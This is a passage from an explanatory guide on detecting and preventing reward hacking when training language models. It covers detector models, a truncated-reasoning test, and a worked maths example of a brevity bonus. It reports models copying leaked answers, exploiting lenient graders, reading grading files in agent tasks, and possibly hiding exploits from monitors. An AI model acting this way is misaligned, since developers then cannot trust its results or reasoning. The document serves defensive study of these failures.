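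*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that tracking individual features such as length helps only with known weaknesses. It describes a stress test of the scorer in which the developer changes the formatting of some outputs and damages the meaning of others. If the score changes more in response to formatting than to meaning, its recent gains are suspect.

The developer also has to read outputs, and should read the top-scoring one in each group, especially in groups with no correct answer. Reading only the highest total scores across all groups can miss gaming. With a brevity bonus of 0.2, a correct short answer scores 1.2 and a wrong one-word guess scores 0.2, so a list of top scorers will contain no such guesses. But in a group where every answer is wrong, the guess gets the largest advantage.

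Comparing several outputs side by side helps detect gaming. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.2 detected 63% of gaming when it compared transcripts and 45% when it evaluated them one at a time.

A language model can do the first check for gaming. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested six models as detectors in *RH-Detect*. The most accurate was right 93% of the time and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean outputs. If 1% of outputs are gamed and such a detector catches nine in ten of them, it will flag about 9 gamed outputs and 22 clean ones in every thousand, so a person still has to read what it flags. The four strongest detectors with full results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long transcripts with tool use than on other material.

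### Testing the finished model

After training, the developer should remove the constraint and measure accuracy again. For the maths model, this means allowing many more tokens and telling the model to take as long as it needs. For a tool bonus, it means taking the tool away, and for recontextualization, testing with a neutral prompt. If accuracy recovers, the model still has the ability, but if it doesn't, training may have done lasting damage.

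Yoon and colleagues made this comparison on leading models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request got a quality rating of 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the rating fell to 2.00. The second answer passed the constraint check, but the model could clearly handle the request when the constraint was absent.

They also separated prompts by whether each model had met the constraints before training. With constraint checks as the only reward, quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the model passed only after training, and by 1.26 points where it passed both before and after. Training therefore made answers worse even where the model already met the constraints. The maths developer can run the same check on problems that the starting model already solved in under 4,000 tokens.

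The last tests should use formats and constraints not used in training. The maths developer could ask for the answer in a sentence instead of a marked box, or set a limit of 2,000 tokens. On three benchmarks with detailed scoring criteria, the models trained only on constraint checks beat their starting versions in 14 of 45 comparisons.

### Gaming that does not show in the written reasoning

A model can exploit a loophole and still write reasoning that looks honest. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, look for this by measuring how early the reasoning is already enough to earn the reward. The idea is that a loophole usually takes less work than the task. For one maths output, the test runs like this:

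1. Cut the model's reasoning at several points, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
2. At each cut, close the reasoning section and make the model answer. Do this five times and average the reward.
3. Plot average reward against the share of reasoning kept, and take the area under the curve.
4. Flag the output if its area is larger than the starting model's average.

Suppose an honest solution earns average rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, for an area of 0.35. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1 at the same points, for an area of about 0.98.

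Wang and colleagues planted loopholes in maths and coding tasks. In one maths version, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the grader accepted any negative number, and models learned to put a minus sign in front of their answers. The researchers identified gamed outputs by replacing the hint with a wrong one or using a grader without the loophole.

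They compared the test with a larger language model that read the reasoning and looked for cheating. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of gamed outputs found with the share of flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers, the test approached 1.0 in maths, while the larger model levelled off near 0.7. In coding, the test scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1. When only part of the maths data contained a loophole, the test still rose above 0.8. Reasoning length and drift from the original model looked similar in gaming and honest runs, so neither would have revealed the gaming.

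The researchers also tried to find an unknown loophole by sorting outputs into two clusters by score and asking a language model what distinguished them. The model identified the disguised problem numbers. This is weak evidence that the method can discover loopholes, because the researchers had already explained in the prompt that gamed cases typically have hints at the start of the question.

The test has several limits:

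- **Easy questions.** A model may know the answer before it finishes reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, could extract two large models' answers early on questions that mostly required recall, but much less so on graduate-level science questions. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) also found that answers often settle early. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this effect on questions known to have no loophole.
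- **Multiple choice.** A model can guess from the options without using its reasoning.
- **A bad baseline.** If the starting model already games some questions, the threshold is too high.
- **No reasoning.** One small coding model stopped writing any reasoning, which left nothing to cut.
- **Use as a reward.** Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high scores would teach models to hide the exploit until the end of their reasoning, though they didn't test this.

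This test needs extra care when the run includes a length constraint. A model that honestly finds the answer after 2,000 tokens and then rechecks it for another 6,000 will get a high score, and the score will fall if a brevity bonus trains the model to stop rechecking. The developer should also use only the task reward in this test, because cutting the reasoning can bring an output under the length limit and earn it the bonus.

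Reading the model's reasoning is still worthwhile. When Wang and colleagues disguised the leaked answer as a calculation, the model had to write out the steps to use it, and the language model reading that reasoning caught the model using it more easily.

### Checking models that use tools

An agent can find exploits in files and programs as well as in its reward. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 multi-step tasks such as cleaning data and searching server logs. Each task had an honest solution and some natural shortcuts. In one log search, OpenAI's o3 found a file of grading data and copied the answers in two tool calls, compared with about eight for the honest solution.

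The models exploited the tasks in 0% to 13.9% of cases. DeepSeek-V3, which had mostly supervised training after pretraining, did so in 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which starts from the same base model but was trained with reinforcement learning instead, did so in 13.9%. Their confidence intervals, 0.1% to 2.6% and 10.0% to 18.5%, do not overlap.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards for accuracy and format only, so a simple reward did not prevent exploits. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models' later training differed in other ways. Results for individual job types deserve less weight, because Thaman reports rates as low as 0.4% for a single type, while one exploit in the stated sample would be more than 1%.

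A developer checking a finished model should test it on hard tasks as well as easy ones, because all 13 models exploited harder versions of the jobs more often, including two Claude models whose rates rose from 0% to 1.8% and 1.2%. Among models that showed their reasoning, 28% of exploits came without an explicit justification, so the developer should also log which files the model reads and changes. Stricter checks and file permissions cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in task success.

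### A worked decision for the maths model

The numbers in this example are invented. The developer wants most answers under 4,000 tokens and, before training, sets the conditions for releasing the model. At least 70% of answers must be under the limit, and accuracy may be at most 2 points lower overall and 3 points lower on hard problems than for a model trained on the task reward alone.

The test set has 400 easy, 400 medium and 200 hard problems. The developer trains three seeds with the task reward alone and three with a bonus of 0.2 for any short answer, using standard GRPO. After seeing the results, the developer revises the bonus and trains three more. The table gives averages over the seeds:

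| | Before training | Task reward only | Bonus of 0.2 for any short answer | Revised bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems correct | 85% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Medium problems correct | 55% | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| Hard problems correct | 15% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| All problems correct | 59.0% | 67.8% | 65.0% | 67.6% |
| Answers under 4,000 tokens | 45% | 30% | 94% | 74% |
| Hard problems: wrong answers under 50 tokens | 0% | 0% | 78% | 0% |

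Total reward rises throughout the first bonus run. On the test set it ends at 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.94 = 0.84, while the comparison model would score 0.74 under the same formula. But the separate curves show that by step 80, more than 90% of answers earn the bonus and accuracy on hard problems has started to fall.

The developer reads the 50 highest-scoring answers and finds only good, short solutions. But in groups with no correct answer, the highest-scoring answers are nearly all one-line guesses.

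After training, the overall drop in score of 2.8 points is not decisive. The three seeds scored 64.2%, 65.1% and 65.7%, against 67.1%, 67.9% and 68.4% for the comparison runs, and a 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 1.2 to 4.4 points. The 12-point drop on the 160 hard problems, which the comparison model solved 15% of the time on average, is much clearer. On these problems, a guess earned a reward of 0.2, more than the roughly 0.15 that an attempt earned on average.

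The developer then tells the model to take as long as it needs. Accuracy on hard problems rises only to 14%, so the model has learned to give up even when there is no pressure to be brief. Scores on the truncated-reasoning test are about the same as before training, so there is no sign that the model is also exploiting the grader.

**The first decision is to revise.** The model fails the condition for hard problems, so the developer can't release it. Dropping the constraint would be premature, because accuracy on easy and medium problems barely fell and the cause of the damage is clear. The developer gives the bonus only for correct answers, cuts it to 0.05 and removes the division by the standard deviation. A wrong guess now gets no reward, and the model can gain from the bonus only if it loses less than about 5% of its correct answers.

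**The developer's second decision is to ship the revised model.** It meets all three conditions, and the guesses are gone. Its seeds scored 67.0%, 67.5% and 68.3%, so the 95% interval for the overall loss extends to about 1.7 points, which is within the limit. The one-point gap on hard problems is only two problems out of 200, so the developer adds more hard problems to the test set for the next version. If the revised bonus had still reduced accuracy on hard problems too much, the developer would have dropped it and accepted longer answers.
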